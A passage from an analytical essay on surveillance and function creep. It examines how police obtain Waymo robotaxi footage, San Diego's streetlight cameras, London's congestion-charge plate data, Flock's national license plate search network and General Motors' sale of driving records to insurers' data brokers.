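- In Tempe the same year, police followed up twice about an SUV that had rear-ended a Waymo, then suspended the investigation a month later.
- In Mesa in 2024, a company representative cited privacy and identified the other vehicle only as a silver Honda SUV. The officer closed the case on the spot.
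- In Phoenix later that year, a truck hit an empty Waymo. A roadside specialist told the officer that the cameras "capture a lot" but that more senior people controlled the footage. The case file ends there.

Waymo owned the damaged car in all four cases but did not produce the evidence. Josh Kolsrud, a defence lawyer and former prosecutor, suspects that the company wants to limit its liability. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, thinks companies may not want courts to see their cars brake for things that aren't there. According to the article, neither offered evidence for these explanations.

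A better explanation may be that officers did not seek warrants for the footage. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order, and the article does not mention an officer obtaining one in any of the four cases. Few officers are likely to apply for a warrant over minor damage such as a dented bumper. The missing video also can't fully explain the Chandler outcome, because a passenger had photographed the fleeing car's plate and given it to the police.

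Waymo acted differently after a fatal crash in Tempe in September 2025. An 18-year-old motorcyclist hit a turning Waymo, and seconds later a Chevrolet Camaro struck him and drove off. Waymo said it gave the police the Camaro's plate, according to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) credits video analysis and a license plate with identifying the driver, and officers went to her home shortly after the crash. Neither account mentions a warrant. The police may have obtained one in the early morning, but it seems at least as likely that Waymo gave them the plate without one. If so, the company decides case by case, and a death in a crash involving its own car is a strong reason to help.

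### Waymo's policy and what outsiders can check

Waymo's standard statement on police requests has barely changed since 2022. It told VICE that it will "challenge, limit or reject requests" that are too broad or lack proper legal grounds, and it gave the Phoenix reporters nearly the same sentence in November 2026. Its description of the legal process it requires has varied more. Waymo told the Arizona station ABC15 that it required valid legal process, including a warrant, "as a general matter". It told the Bloomberg reporters that it generally requires a warrant or court order. By 2025, according to Jeffrey, it listed a warrant, subpoena or court order.

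Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* praises the company for pushing back on police requests at all, after co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana publicly repeated its policy. But the headline, which has Waymo telling police to "get a warrant", overstates that policy, because Waymo also accepts subpoenas. The article notes that a subpoena is much easier to get than a warrant, since it doesn't require probable cause.

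The privacy policy is worded even more loosely. Its list of how Waymo uses information mentions "enforceable governmental requests", while its list of grounds for disclosing information to others says only "governmental request". The difference may be careless drafting, and Waymo's public statements point to the stricter reading. But the second list covers giving data to the police, and on its plain wording an informal request from a detective might be enough.

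Nobody outside Waymo can say how it applies these rules. Google publishes a transparency report on government demands for user data, and Neuman writes that it covers all of Google's platforms, including Waymo. Google received nearly 290,000 requests worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of them. The report does not appear to give Waymo's share. If police had sent Waymo 1,000 requests in those six months, they would be about 0.3% of the total, too few for a reader to notice. The report may not include all requests to Waymo, since Waymo describes itself as operating independently from Google.

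Bloomberg's count of ten warrants is therefore still the best public figure, but it is out of date because it came from two metropolitan areas in 2023. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and now covers more than four million a week in over 15 American cities. The number of requests has probably grown a good deal, but there is no public basis for estimating how much. It is also unknown how often Waymo narrows a request and how often it complies with the request as first made. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also asked whether police ever get live access to the cameras. In none of the cases described here did police receive a live feed.

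### Parked Teslas and delivery robots

Tesla's cars can also film their surroundings while parked, and San Francisco detectives want that video. To get it, police usually have to deal with the car's individual owner. The San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*, reports that officers sometimes obtain a warrant to tow the "witness" vehicle so that they don't lose the recording. An owner who isn't suspected of anything can therefore temporarily lose the use of the car because of where it was parked.

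Towing a Tesla intrudes more on one person than a request to Waymo does on anyone, but the work involved limits how often police will do it, since they would have to find each car and justify each tow. A single request to Waymo can cover every car that drove through a neighbourhood, and the company has a team to handle such requests. The Bloomberg reporters identified this convenience as new with robotaxis, compared with going from shop to shop asking for security tapes.

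Delivery robots are more like robotaxis in this respect, because a company runs the fleet. Serve Robotics, whose small wheeled robots carry Uber Eats orders along the pavements of Los Angeles, gave video from at least one robot to the city's police as evidence in a criminal case. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* documented this in 2023, using emails obtained through public records requests. As with the San Francisco guide, the public learned of the arrangement because records laws apply to police departments, though not to private companies such as Serve and Waymo.

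### What the footage is worth and who bears the cost

Victims have the strongest claim to this footage. The Chandler cyclist was 32 and in critical condition, and a legible plate would probably have identified the driver. Footage can also clear people. In 2022 a teenager in Mesa reported that a man beside the Waymo she had ordered had offered to charge her phone and then tried to force her into his car. A detective remembered a departmental flyer about driverless car footage and asked Waymo for the video, which contradicted the story. The detective told Bloomberg that she saw no evidence of a crime and could close the case sooner. Without the video, the man might have faced a false accusation of attempted kidnapping.

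The footage doesn't always help police. It settled the Mesa case and probably helped in Tempe, but it showed no licence plate in Chandler, no Dodge in the Yusufi case and no usable face after the yoga studio burglary. The six or so cases that interested journalists are a poor sample, and routine successes may never make the news, but these cases don't support the idea that police lose a great deal whenever Waymo insists on a warrant. Even John McCammon, whose San Francisco flat was one of several that a burglar broke into, had mixed feelings about police using the footage. He was wary of giving them another tool, and already regarded the Waymos on his street as a "constant irritant".

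Robotaxis record people who never agreed to it. EFF warns that a fleet's recordings could reveal someone's commutes, visits to friends and trips to a doctor or lawyer. In the warrants described here, police requested much less, usually footage of a few streets over some minutes or hours. But the Chandler warrant covered a square mile, and because a fleet now records the same streets many times a day, a similar warrant would probably return far more footage than in 2019.

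Blurring is the main safeguard against such footage becoming a record of named people's movements. Waymo told the Bloomberg reporters that it blurs faces and plates in the footage it gives to police. Two of the San Francisco burglary warrants mention this practice and ask instead for "a true and accurate depiction of the vehicle's recordings." The outcome of these two demands is not public. A judge can order Waymo to hand over an unblurred copy only if one exists. The Tempe case suggests that Waymo keeps one at least for a while, because the company was able to read the Camaro's plate.

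If the faces were not blurred, police could run the footage through face recognition software to look for one person across many clips. Waymo says it does not use face recognition, but that would not bind the police. No published account of these cases reports that police have used face recognition on robotaxi video, but The Star shows that detectives have already tried to get around the blurring.

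### What limits access now

Company policy mostly determines when police are called and what footage they can get. Waymo decided that a rider firing a toy gun justified calling the police and that a dented bumper did not justify handing over video. It also decided how soon to delete the cabin recording of a burglar. The published accounts do not mention a statute that determined any of these outcomes.

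Judges are involved only when police file a formal application for footage, and they usually hear only the police's side before signing it. The company may object if it thinks the request is too broad, but the people in the footage have no part in the process. Techdirt fears that courts would side with a police department that challenged Waymo's policy. They could rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine could cover a rider's account and route. It fits pedestrians poorly because they gave Waymo nothing, but American courts have traditionally recognised little privacy for people in plain view on a public street.

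Techdirt's other worry is the automobile exception, which lets police search a vehicle without a warrant. This worry seems weaker because police still need probable cause (Techdirt mistakenly says the exception lowers that standard), and a rule about searching cars does not obviously extend to recordings on a company's server.

Bystanders have stronger legal protection in Britain, where they have a right to request or erase footage, but the police can still obtain it first. Californians also have a right to deletion "in some circumstances", as Waymo puts it, but the examples of visual data it lists for them are profile pictures and video from inside the car, not footage of people on the pavement. EFF wants privacy laws that cover both the data these cars process and police access to it. Experts consulted by Bloomberg thought only comprehensive legislation could stop overly broad requests,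 and such legislation had been stalled in the United States for years.

Company policy can also change. Amid controversy over data collection by Ring, its doorbell business, Amazon began to offer end-to-end encryption, which prevents Amazon itself from viewing the video, and asked police to make their requests publicly in its app. It also revealed in 2022 that it had given police footage in emergencies without the owners' permission, which lawmakers criticised. Ring's customers could press for better terms because they had bought the cameras. Waymo's stance has a similar commercial basis, since Gizmodo, quoted by Techdirt, described it as a way to preserve riders' trust. This gives Waymo a stronger reason to be careful with cabin video than with footage of people who have never been inside its cars.

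## Streetlights and toll cameras that police came to use

A detective who wants robotaxi video has to deal with a company, which may object. If a public body owns the cameras, the detective deals with another part of government and may not need a judge. Police in San Diego and London gained access to fixed camera networks this way. San Diego's cameras came with energy-saving streetlights, and hardly anyone noticed when police began using the cameras. London's cameras enforced a road charge, and a government minister publicly signed a certificate giving police access to their data.

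### What San Diego bought and what it disclosed

On 13 December 2016, San Diego's city council unanimously approved a streetlight contract with Current, then a subsidiary of General Electric (GE). The staff summary in the City of San Diego's *Request for Council Action* (2016), the packet prepared for the vote, describes an energy project. The city would replace about 14,000 lights with LEDs that it could dim remotely, save an estimated $2.4 million a year on electricity, and use the savings to repay a $30.3 million loan from GE over 13 years. About 3,200 of the poles would also carry a "sensor node" to count vehicles and pedestrians, find empty parking spaces and measure things like temperature and noise.

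Neither the summary nor the ordinance mentions a camera, though the ordinance lists traffic control, parking and "public safety" as new uses for the poles. The details are in the contract, in the same packet. Each node had up to two high-definition video cameras "for human consumption", two low-resolution cameras for software, microphones and a 512-gigabyte drive. The specifications include "No externally visible cameras". One exhibit describes a service for fetching photos and video from any light for about seven days after recording. A price sheet lists gunshot detection and "Surveillance", the latter with software from a company called Genetec.

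| | Summary and ordinance | Contract exhibits | In practice by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video cameras | No mention | Up to two per node for human viewers, hidden from outside | Filmed day and night, with five days of storage |
| Microphones | No mention | Included | Installed but, according to police, not active |
| Police use | "Public safety" among the uses of the poles | "Surveillance" and gunshot detection on a price sheet | Police had used video since August 2018 |

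The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) argues that the city council had the information to know what it was buying, because the ordinance included the words "public safety" and the exhibit included "photos and video". The report is accurate on this, but few people seem to have read that far. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, reported that staff had recommended "immediate action", that the hearings lasted a few minutes and that members mostly asked about the interest rate and maintenance. One member, Chris Cate, did remember surveillance coming up at a briefing, and said staff had assured him that police could not access the raw video.

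By Cate's account, the problem was worse than small print, because at least one council member heard about the cameras and got a wrong answer. The city's project director also stressed to the press that the cameras did not capture video at the time, according to Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance*. The launch announcement, available as SoundThinking's *San Diego to Deploy World’s Largest Smart City IoT Platform*, quotes a city official who called the project "a smart city app store". One local paper, La Prensa San Diego, did notice the cameras. Its *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program*, published after the project came back to the council in July 2017, told readers that the "sensor nodes" were cameras and microphones. The wider controversy began more than a year later.

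The packet also helps explain why the system was likely to attract new users. Its cash-flow projection shows energy savings and a rebate exceeding the first year's loan payment by $2,963. The project could break even only because GE waived that year's charges for data services, which it priced at about $1.57 million. In the contract, the city agreed to introduce GE's representatives to individual departments to help find "sponsorship and budget" for the services once the free year ended. The contract doesn't name the police, but they were probably going to be among the departments approached, because the city had thousands of cameras and no money to run them.

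### How police gained access

According to Voice of San Diego, police began to realise in 2017 what the lights could do, but they first asked for video in August 2018, after a killing in the downtown Gaslamp Quarter. The San Diego County Grand Jury's *Smart Streetlights* (2022) reports that cameras in that district helped show that a homicide suspect had acted in self-defence, apparently in the same case.

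A month later the city bought a regular service, committing $456,000 to Genetec in a purchase order dated 17 September (City of San Diego, 2018). Genetec's software pulled recordings off the nodes when an authorised officer asked for them. The order went through the sustainability office as part of the lighting project, so the energy programme paid for police access. The service required no new equipment on the poles, and officers did not need a judge's approval to request recordings.

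The police department wrote its own rules for the video in March 2019, seven months after its first request. The rules let the chief of police choose who may view footage, and they forbid face recognition, plate readers and zoom on the streetlights. They require a log but not a warrant. The City of San Diego (2019) told residents in a fact sheet that police could request video only when investigating serious crimes, but under the police procedure, severity is one consideration among several. The log later included cases of vandalism and illegal dumping.

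In early 2019, two council members who had voted for the lights, Cate and Scott Sherman, learned that police were using the cameras when Voice of San Diego contacted them. Officials held a public meeting about the cameras around the same time, more than two years after the vote. Most residents heard of the cameras that year from news reports, according to Marx's *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*. Erik Caldwell, the city's deputy chief operating officer, conceded that the city "could have done a better job of communicating the change".

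### What San Diego's police gained

San Diego published more about results than most cities. Police used the footage 164 times in about the first 13 months, and fewer than 100 officers could view it, according to Security Today's *Activists Protest Rollout of ‘Smart Streetlamps’ Across San Diego* (2019). By October 2020, police had used it at least 392 times.

The City Attorney's Office wrote that police credited the lights with helping to solve more than 100 crimes. It also listed, by type, the investigations in which the cameras had "assisted", including 44 homicides or attempted homicides, 36 serious collisions and 33 felony assaults. The full list totals 246, the number of cases in which police had asked for video, so it counts requests and is little evidence of how often the footage helped.

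Ubicquia, a Florida company that bought the sensor platform from Current in May 2020, went further and said the lights had helped solve more than 380 violent crimes in two years. That is nearly the total number of times police had used the lights for any purpose, including illegal dumping cases. The police log supports a lower figure. Voice of San Diego found that investigators had tagged 29% of the video pulls as "not helpful", and that another 16% had not led to charges or prosecution, though some of those cases were still open. That leaves about 215 cases in which the footage may have contributed to a charge. This is a rough measure of the footage's usefulness, because video that clears a suspect is valuable but leads to no charge.

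Some of the cases are impressive. After robbers in disguise killed a shop owner in October 2018, the streetlights tracked one of them for ten blocks, until he took off his mask. In another case, a driver who had run a red light and killed a passenger blamed the other driver, the victim's husband, and the footage proved the husband was not at fault. The cameras could not pan or zoom, but for up to five days after an event, a detective could use them to follow anyone from light to light. Vice's *Streetlight Spy Cameras Have Led to a Massive Privacy Backlash* reports that police used the cameras during the Black Lives Matter protests in June and July 2020 to identify protesters and people accused of vandalism and assault.

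### The bill and the switch-off

Meanwhile the programme was falling short of its original purposes. NBC 7 San Diego's *Memo Reveals Huge Cost Overruns For San Diego's ‘Smart Streetlights'* describes a February 2020 internal memo in which Caldwell wrote that energy savings would be about $800,000 a year lower than the city had projected, and that each node would cost $667 a year to run, not $360. The memo also split what the council had seen as one loan into $19 million for lights and $11.23 million for sensors. In July 2018, a month before the first police request, managers had concluded that the programme lacked oversight and technical expertise.

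San Diego's streetlight cameras never produced valuable information for transport planning, according to *Under Pressure From Privacy Advocates, San Diego Mayor Shuts Down Streetlight Cameras*, Bowen's report for the local broadcaster KPBS. Voice of San Diego later reported that about a third of them did not work properly. The city had also spent $2.9 million of federal anti-poverty grants on the project, and justified this by placing cameras in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. That is hard to reconcile with the City Attorney's statement that the sustainability department had chosen locations solely for their planning value.

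In the summer of 2020 the council refused to fund the programme. Staff asked Ubicquia to turn everything off. On 1 July its chief executive, Ian Aaron, replied that the traffic and environmental sensors were off but that he would keep the cameras running for the police at no charge. Mayor Kevin Faulconer agreed. For about ten weeks, police were the only users of a network the city had bought to save energy and study traffic.

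In early September Faulconer proposed handing the system to the police department, then dropped the idea. On 9 September he ordered staff to cut off access to the video until the council passed a surveillance ordinance. The council had forced him to do this by withholding money; nothing in the contract or the police rules required it.

The order ended routine police access, but the cameras kept recording. They shared a power supply with the lights, and Ubicquia said they had no software off switch. In November 2019 the City Attorney's Office had told the council that the city could end video storage by setting the retention period to zero. When staff asked Ubicquia to do that in September 2020, Aaron refused until the city paid what it owed for the previous year. A month later the cameras were still recording, storing five days of video before overwriting it. Police could still get some of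 it by obtaining a search warrant and removing a card from the pole. The council passed its ordinance and in 2023 approved police cameras on 500 streetlights.

### London's charging cameras

London introduced its congestion charge in February 2003. Cameras around the centre read number plates, and software checks them against a list of payments so that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport agency, can find drivers who haven't paid. The cameras must read every plate to do this, and Open Rights Group's *Automatic Numberplate Recognition* pointed out that the data can show the movements of all vehicles in and out of the centre.

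The Metropolitan Police Service's *Second Annual Report to the Home Secretary* dates an agreement with TfL to 2004, a year after the charge began. The agreement allowed TfL to hand over plate data only to safeguard national security and only under section 28 of the Data Protection Act 1998. That section lifted most of the Act's duties, including purpose limitation, where national security required it, and a minister's signed certificate was conclusive evidence that it did.

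Home Secretary Jacqui Smith signed one in July 2007, the month after two failed car bombs in the West End. Police, who had previously had to ask for data case by case, could now receive all of it in bulk. The government denied that this was a knee-jerk reaction, and the 2004 agreement supports that. The Camden New Journal (2007) reported that police minister Tony McNulty said the Met needed bulk data for terrorism intelligence, and that Home Office chiefs said they would not use it against ordinary crime. It also reported that congestion charge cameras had already supplied footage of the bombers' two Mercedes cars. TfL was then still "finalising protocols" for the new transfers, according to MayorWatch's *C-Charge data to combat terror threat*, so the police had evidently got that footage without bulk access. The footage is good evidence that the cameras were useful, but not that police needed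 data on everyone else's journeys.

The certificate had two safeguards, the national security limit and an annual report to the Home Secretary and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. In emails that the Home Office later released, the Commissioner's office accepted that extending the certificate was proportionate if the Met's case for it was sound, but complained that reporting had "not proceeded as smoothly as it should". The published reports are redacted, so outsiders have less to judge by than they do with San Diego's log.

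The extension on 16 July 2011 added the cameras of the Low Emission Zone, which charges the most polluting lorries and vans, again "for national security purposes only", according to the Home Office's covering letter, *Certificate Issued Under Section 28 of the Data Protection Act 1998*. The congestion charge covers a small central area, but the emission zone covers almost all of Greater London, so police could now use the data to follow a car across most of the city for the same purpose.

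The national security limit ended in 2015, when the mayor delegated powers to TfL so that it could share the data to help prevent and detect crime in general. The legal basis was a power to promote "social development". The Greater London Authority notes that eight in ten respondents to a 2014 consultation had supported police access. The wording may have raised support. MayorWatch's *Met could store photos of all drivers and passengers entering central London* reprinted questions that asked people, before the one about cameras, whether public bodies should share information "to improve efficiency and save money" and whether they had confidence in the police. I doubt that leading questions explain a margin that large, though, and many Londoners probably did want police to have the data.

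TfL has since upgraded its cameras and can now send police what the Authority calls "Enhanced Contextual Data". In 2022 Siân Berry, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, and the campaign group that had raised the alarm in 2007 began a legal challenge to the mayor's decision to widen access, arguing that he should have consulted Londoners first. Their objection was reasonable, since people who answered a survey in 2014 could hardly have approved the sharing of data that police could not yet receive. The network has also grown in importance. TfL planned the 2023 London-wide expansion of its Ultra Low Emission Zone, which applies to ordinary cars as well as lorries, around the existing charging systems (Transport for London, 2023).

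### Were the changes imperceptible?

San Diego closely fits Koops's definition of function creep. The system's proper activity was lighting and counting, the new one was criminal investigation, and the council never debated the change. The City Attorney in effect denies that anything changed, because "public safety" was a purpose from the start. But if the council had approved a police camera network, the police would probably have known about it and had rules ready. They took over a year to ask for video and seven more months to write the rules. The change was imperceptible to residents and most of the council, but not to GE, which sold the equipment and had priced a surveillance service in 2016. That fits Kornweitz's view that developers build systems to be repurposed.

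London is harder to classify. A minister signed and announced one change, and campaigners denounced it as function creep the next day, so it was not imperceptible. The 2015 change was larger and had a public consultation. But together the steps resemble the Swedish laws described earlier, each of which relied on the one before. The police gained more cameras in 2011, more permitted purposes in 2015 and later more detailed data. The move to more detailed data comes closest to creep in Koops's sense, because a camera upgrade looks like maintenance.

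London's openness did not keep the data from the police, who gained more than San Diego's police and kept it for much longer. In San Diego, anger among people who felt deceived helped end routine access about two years after it began. This does not show that secrecy is safer, because the cities' circumstances differed. San Diego's council controlled an annual budget that it could withhold, and the decision came during national protests about policing, while London had just experienced attempted car bombings. Openness did help Londoners contest police access by giving them a stated limit, a regulator's objection on file and a formal decision that opponents could take to court. San Diegans had to find out about the access before they could contest it.

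### Roadside sensors for self-driving cars

Neither city built its system for autonomous vehicles, but road agencies are now installing equipment that does similar work. Roadside units exchange V2X messages with passing vehicles, and some have cameras or lidar that can warn a car about a pedestrian it cannot see. San Diego's nodes did much of the same work from similar poles, detecting vehicles, measuring their speed and counting pedestrians. GE also advertised the cameras as "future proof" because it could activate new kinds of analysis by software update. A transport department that buys roadside units with this feature does not yet know everything they will be able to do.

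Portland, Oregon, used the same GE hardware as San Diego for planning and did not keep video, according to the City Attorney's Office. The sensors could evidently count traffic without leaving anything for detectives to request. A unit that warns cars about pedestrians could probably also work without keeping video, except for a sample of clips to check for mistakes.

Deleting the data is a less easy solution in London, because the city has to identify whoever owes the charge. If cities begin to charge robotaxis by the mile or for entering the centre, they will also need identifiable records and a rule about who else may use them. Germany's truck toll law, for example, keeps toll data from the police.

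Abramsky (2026), in *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up*, reports for The Nation that the city council has renewed funding for the police streetlight cameras and that Waymo's cars are increasingly common in San Diego. A detective investigating a hit-and-run there can check the streetlight footage before deciding whether to ask Waymo for footage from its cars.

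## Pooled license plate searches and the sale of driving records

San Diego's detectives searched their own city's cameras, and London's police searched those of another public body in the same city. An American police department that owns license plate readers can open its records to thousands of agencies in other states. The best-known network belongs to Flock Safety, a Georgia company founded in 2017. Flock built it for police, so a detective's search is not in itself an example of function creep. The changes were in who could search a town's cameras and what they were looking for.

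A company that collects data can also sell it. General Motors (GM) recorded how its customers drove as part of a feature that gave them feedback. GM sold the records to two data brokers, which supplied driving data to car insurers.

### How one town's cameras join a national search

A Flock camera photographs passing cars, and software reads each plate and its issuing state. The record also includes the place, the time and the car's appearance. In a proposal to the city of Centerville, Ohio, Flock Safety lists make, body type, colour, decals, bumper stickers and roof racks as search filters, so an officer can look for a car without knowing its plate.

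The system then compares the plate with "hot lists" of wanted vehicles. According to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), each reading has a confidence score, and the software drops doubtful readings before it alerts anyone. An officer is supposed to check the plate by eye before acting. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, says people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts.

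That figure probably excludes the case of Amber Newell. In August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped her at gunpoint after an alert linked her car to a homicide. Watford (2026), writing for the news service Stateline, reports that a Milwaukee police employee had failed to remove an outdated entry from the system. The camera had apparently read her plate correctly. Newell said it was the second time that week that police had stopped her at gunpoint.

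Flock Safety stores data on every car its cameras record, whether or not the car matches a list, and the department that owns the camera decides who else may search that data. A municipal contract with Flock describes two levels of sharing. With a direct share, a department gives a nearby agency full access, including live alerts and searches by a car's appearance. The nationwide network is far larger but offers more limited access, letting any participating agency look up a plate on every camera whose owner has opted in.

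Flock gives departments a good reason to join. The Centerville proposal offers more than a billion extra plate readings a month "without purchasing more cameras". If a town with 20 cameras gained lookups on 80,000, its officers could search 4,000 times as many cameras as the town had paid for. The town's drivers get little in return, and nobody asks them. *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that Flock told a US senator that 75% of its police customers had enrolled in the national lookup. Police in Massachusetts were sharing drivers' movements with a network of 7,000 agencies and organisations.

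### What the search logs revealed

The system logs the user, agency, time and stated reason for each search. Flock Safety presents this as a safeguard. In *Flock's response to common concerns*, its slides for a city council, the company addresses concerns about accountability by pointing out that the system requires a law enforcement reason for every search.

The log is a good record of who searched, but it often doesn't show why. Officers could originally type anything as the reason, and My Privacy Blog gives "investigation" and "susp" as typical entries. Flock later replaced the text field with a list of approved reasons.

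Even so, most of what the public knows about outside searches comes from these logs. In Virginia, reporters found that thousands of outside agencies had searched drivers' histories more than seven million times in 12 months, and that about 3,000 of those searches, or roughly one in 2,300, were related to immigration. That count is a minimum, because the reporters could identify immigration searches only by their stated reasons.

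The Virginia case also shows that federal agents do not need their own access. Stanley reports that the Warren County Sheriff's Office ran more immigration searches than any other agency in the state, and that the office confirmed it ran them at the request of federal immigration agents. A department spokesperson said the sharing had since ended.

Federal access was more direct in Illinois. My Privacy Blog, a weak source, reports that an August 2025 audit by Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias found that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection use cameras on the state's roads. Flock had said for months that it had no contracts with federal agencies. SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras* reports that the federal searches conflicted with state law and that Evanston made Flock remove 19 cameras that month. Live Science's *AI systems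 are enabling mass surveillance in the US* puts the border agency's access at more than 80,000 cameras nationwide.

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that police in Texas, which bans most abortions, had searched Flock cameras across the country without a warrant. The case came to light because an officer was unusually frank in the search log, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock accepted this account and complained of "misinformation".

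EFF then obtained the department's documents. According to Stanley, they show that police had opened a "death investigation", asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, and sent detectives to interview her and read her text messages. They contain no mention of concern for her health.

If the officer had written "investigation", the search would have been one of millions, and probably nobody outside the department would have heard of it. The list of approved reasons stops officers from typing nonsense, but it may also make this kind of case harder to find, because they can't type anything as revealing as the Texas entry.

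It is also hard to say who was responsible for that search. A Texas officer ran it, hundreds or thousands of departments elsewhere had shared their camera data, and Flock had built the network that connected them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by governments, including Flock's, and found that fragmented systems escape oversight because they spread accountability among so many parties. The Texas search fits that description, though the paper relies on public documents about secretive systems and so cannot measure how often this happens.

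Some officers have also misused license plate searches for personal reasons. The Washington Post counted nearly 50 officers accused of using Flock for unauthorised purposes, many of them to track partners, former partners or relatives. In August 2026 the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired four officers and two civilian employees over searches that involved acquaintances and family members. One of the officers had also let an outside agency into the department's system. Flock's audit tool had flagged the searches as unusual, which shows that misuse can be caught when somebody examines the logs.

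The cameras also have benefits. Langley says Flock helps solve more than a million crimes a year, and that it detected over 20,000 stolen cars and 1,000 missing people in July 2026. There is less independent evidence. The data governance scholar Jess Reia writes in Live Science that the few peer-reviewed studies find little effect on violent crime, although the cameras seem to help police solve crimes such as car theft.

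### Flock's replies and its new rules

Flock's main defence is that its customers control their data. It told NPR in February 2026 that each customer has "sole authority over if, when, and with whom information is shared". But Stanley found that Flock's default contract gave the company a perpetual licence to disclose an agency's data "for investigative purposes", even if the agency had restricted access to its own officers. Boston's police had the clause changed, and other departments could have done the same, but only if someone had read the contract closely.

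Flock changed several of its rules in August 2026, as cities were cancelling their contracts. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) reports more than 130 cancellations. In the most prominent change, Flock now recommends that police keep plate records for seven days, down from a default of 30. For someone who passes one camera twice a day, a seven-day limit reduces the record from 60 sightings to 14.

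Langley justifies the change with the company's own figures, which show that officers complete over 90% of searches "without a full plate" within a week. These figures leave out searches for a known plate, which an officer would use to reconstruct where a particular person had been and which may well go back further.

The new default will also take time to have much effect, because it applies to new police customers while existing ones keep their current retention period. Flock Safety has told its private customers that their retention terms are unchanged. Seven-day retention would not have protected the woman in Texas if police had searched within a week of her journey.

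Detectives who need records for longer can use a new feature called Evidence Mode. Langley describes it as a way to preserve specific data for an active investigation. The ACLU quotes a Flock statement that sounds much broader, saying the system preserves data whenever "a search is tied to a case number". By the end of 2026 Flock will require a case code for every police search except in emergencies. If the broader description is right, the system would then preserve the results of nearly every search, and the people police look up most would benefit least from the shorter retention period. The ACLU recommends a limit of 48 hours.

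Requiring case codes is a reversal for Flock, which had offered them as an option since July 2025. Langley had resisted making them compulsory, and *Flock Safety privacy changes* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as conceding that "we got this one wrong". A code makes a search easier to check against a real case file, so it would probably deter an officer who wants to track an ex-wife, but not a department that has opened a case into an abortion.

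Another new tool lets a city choose the offences for which outsiders may search its cameras. For example, a city could let a neighbouring force search for stolen cars but block immigration searches. The tool presumably relies on the offence that the searching officer enters, so it has the same weakness as the log. An officer searching on behalf of a federal agent could enter a different offence.

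Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has litigated over the technology, called Flock's changes "window dressing" (Fortune, 2026). EFF (2026) accepts that the shorter retention period is significant but objects to companies deciding how much privacy people get. The objection is fair, since Flock could lengthen the default again as easily as it shortened it.

Flock revised its contract terms a week later. *Building on Trust*, a summary by the company's chief legal officer (Haley, 2026), describes the removal of a provision that had let Flock give customers' data to a government agency if someone was at risk of imminent harm. Customers now make that decision, so Flock's February statement to NPR is more accurate than it was at the time. Under the terms, Flock also promises not to sell customers' data, and unauthorised sharing is a breach of contract. The revision does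 not change contracts that customers had negotiated separately. Haley does not mention the perpetual right to use customers' data to "support and improve" Flock's services, which Stanley had found in the February terms.

Contract terms also vary by state. *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (Braga, 2026) gives the example of Connecticut, where Flock can't share plate data for immigration enforcement. The clause follows a state law that, as Flock Safety summarises it, also forbids public agencies to use plate readers to investigate reproductive health care or identify people at protests. Connecticut's agencies may share data with police in New York, Rhode Island and Massachusetts, but only if those police have signed a written attestation. Under these rules, a Texas sheriff could not search Connecticut's cameras, whatever reason the sheriff gave.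 This is stricter than filtering searches by their stated reasons, though it still relies on police in the neighbouring states to honour their attestations.

By November 2026 Flock was asking for state legislation. TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026) reports that Flock's policy director, Andrea Korb, supported independent audits, which Minnesota already requires, but opposed requiring police to get a warrant before searching. Korb argued that warrants would burden officers and make the cameras much less effective. Emily Grimmius of the Libertas Institute, who is working on a warrant bill in Utah, replied that audits find violations only after they have happened.

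The record so far supports Grimmius on timing, since logs exposed the Virginia searches, the Texas search and the Savannah employees after the event. No judge would have signed a warrant to look up an officer's relatives out of curiosity. Korb has a point about effectiveness, since a detective investigating a recent burglary with a partial plate may not have probable cause against anyone. A compromise could require a warrant to search the history of a known plate but not to receive live alerts for stolen cars, though neither Korb nor Grimmius is reported as proposing one.

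### How driving records left General Motors

GM installed OnStar, its communications and navigation system, in most new cars it made after 2015. OnStar can give directions or call an ambulance after a crash. It also supported Smart Driver, a feature that GM marketed as a way to become a safer driver. GM needed data on people's driving to give them feedback, and their cars sent that data to the company.

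Insurance Journal (2025) lists speed, sharp turns, hard braking and seat belt use among the data fields, and reports that GM monitored precise location as often as every three seconds. At that rate, a half-hour drive produces 600 location points. According to *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026), insurers could see how many trips someone had made, when each began and ended, how often the driver braked or accelerated quickly, and whether the car exceeded the speed limit.

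The data reached insurers through LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics. Both are consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for others to use in decisions such as what to charge for insurance. According to the states that sued, GM had promised customers not to give insurers their data without consent, yet it signed contracts indicating that the two companies planned to pass the data to insurers. Some drivers then paid more for their insurance.

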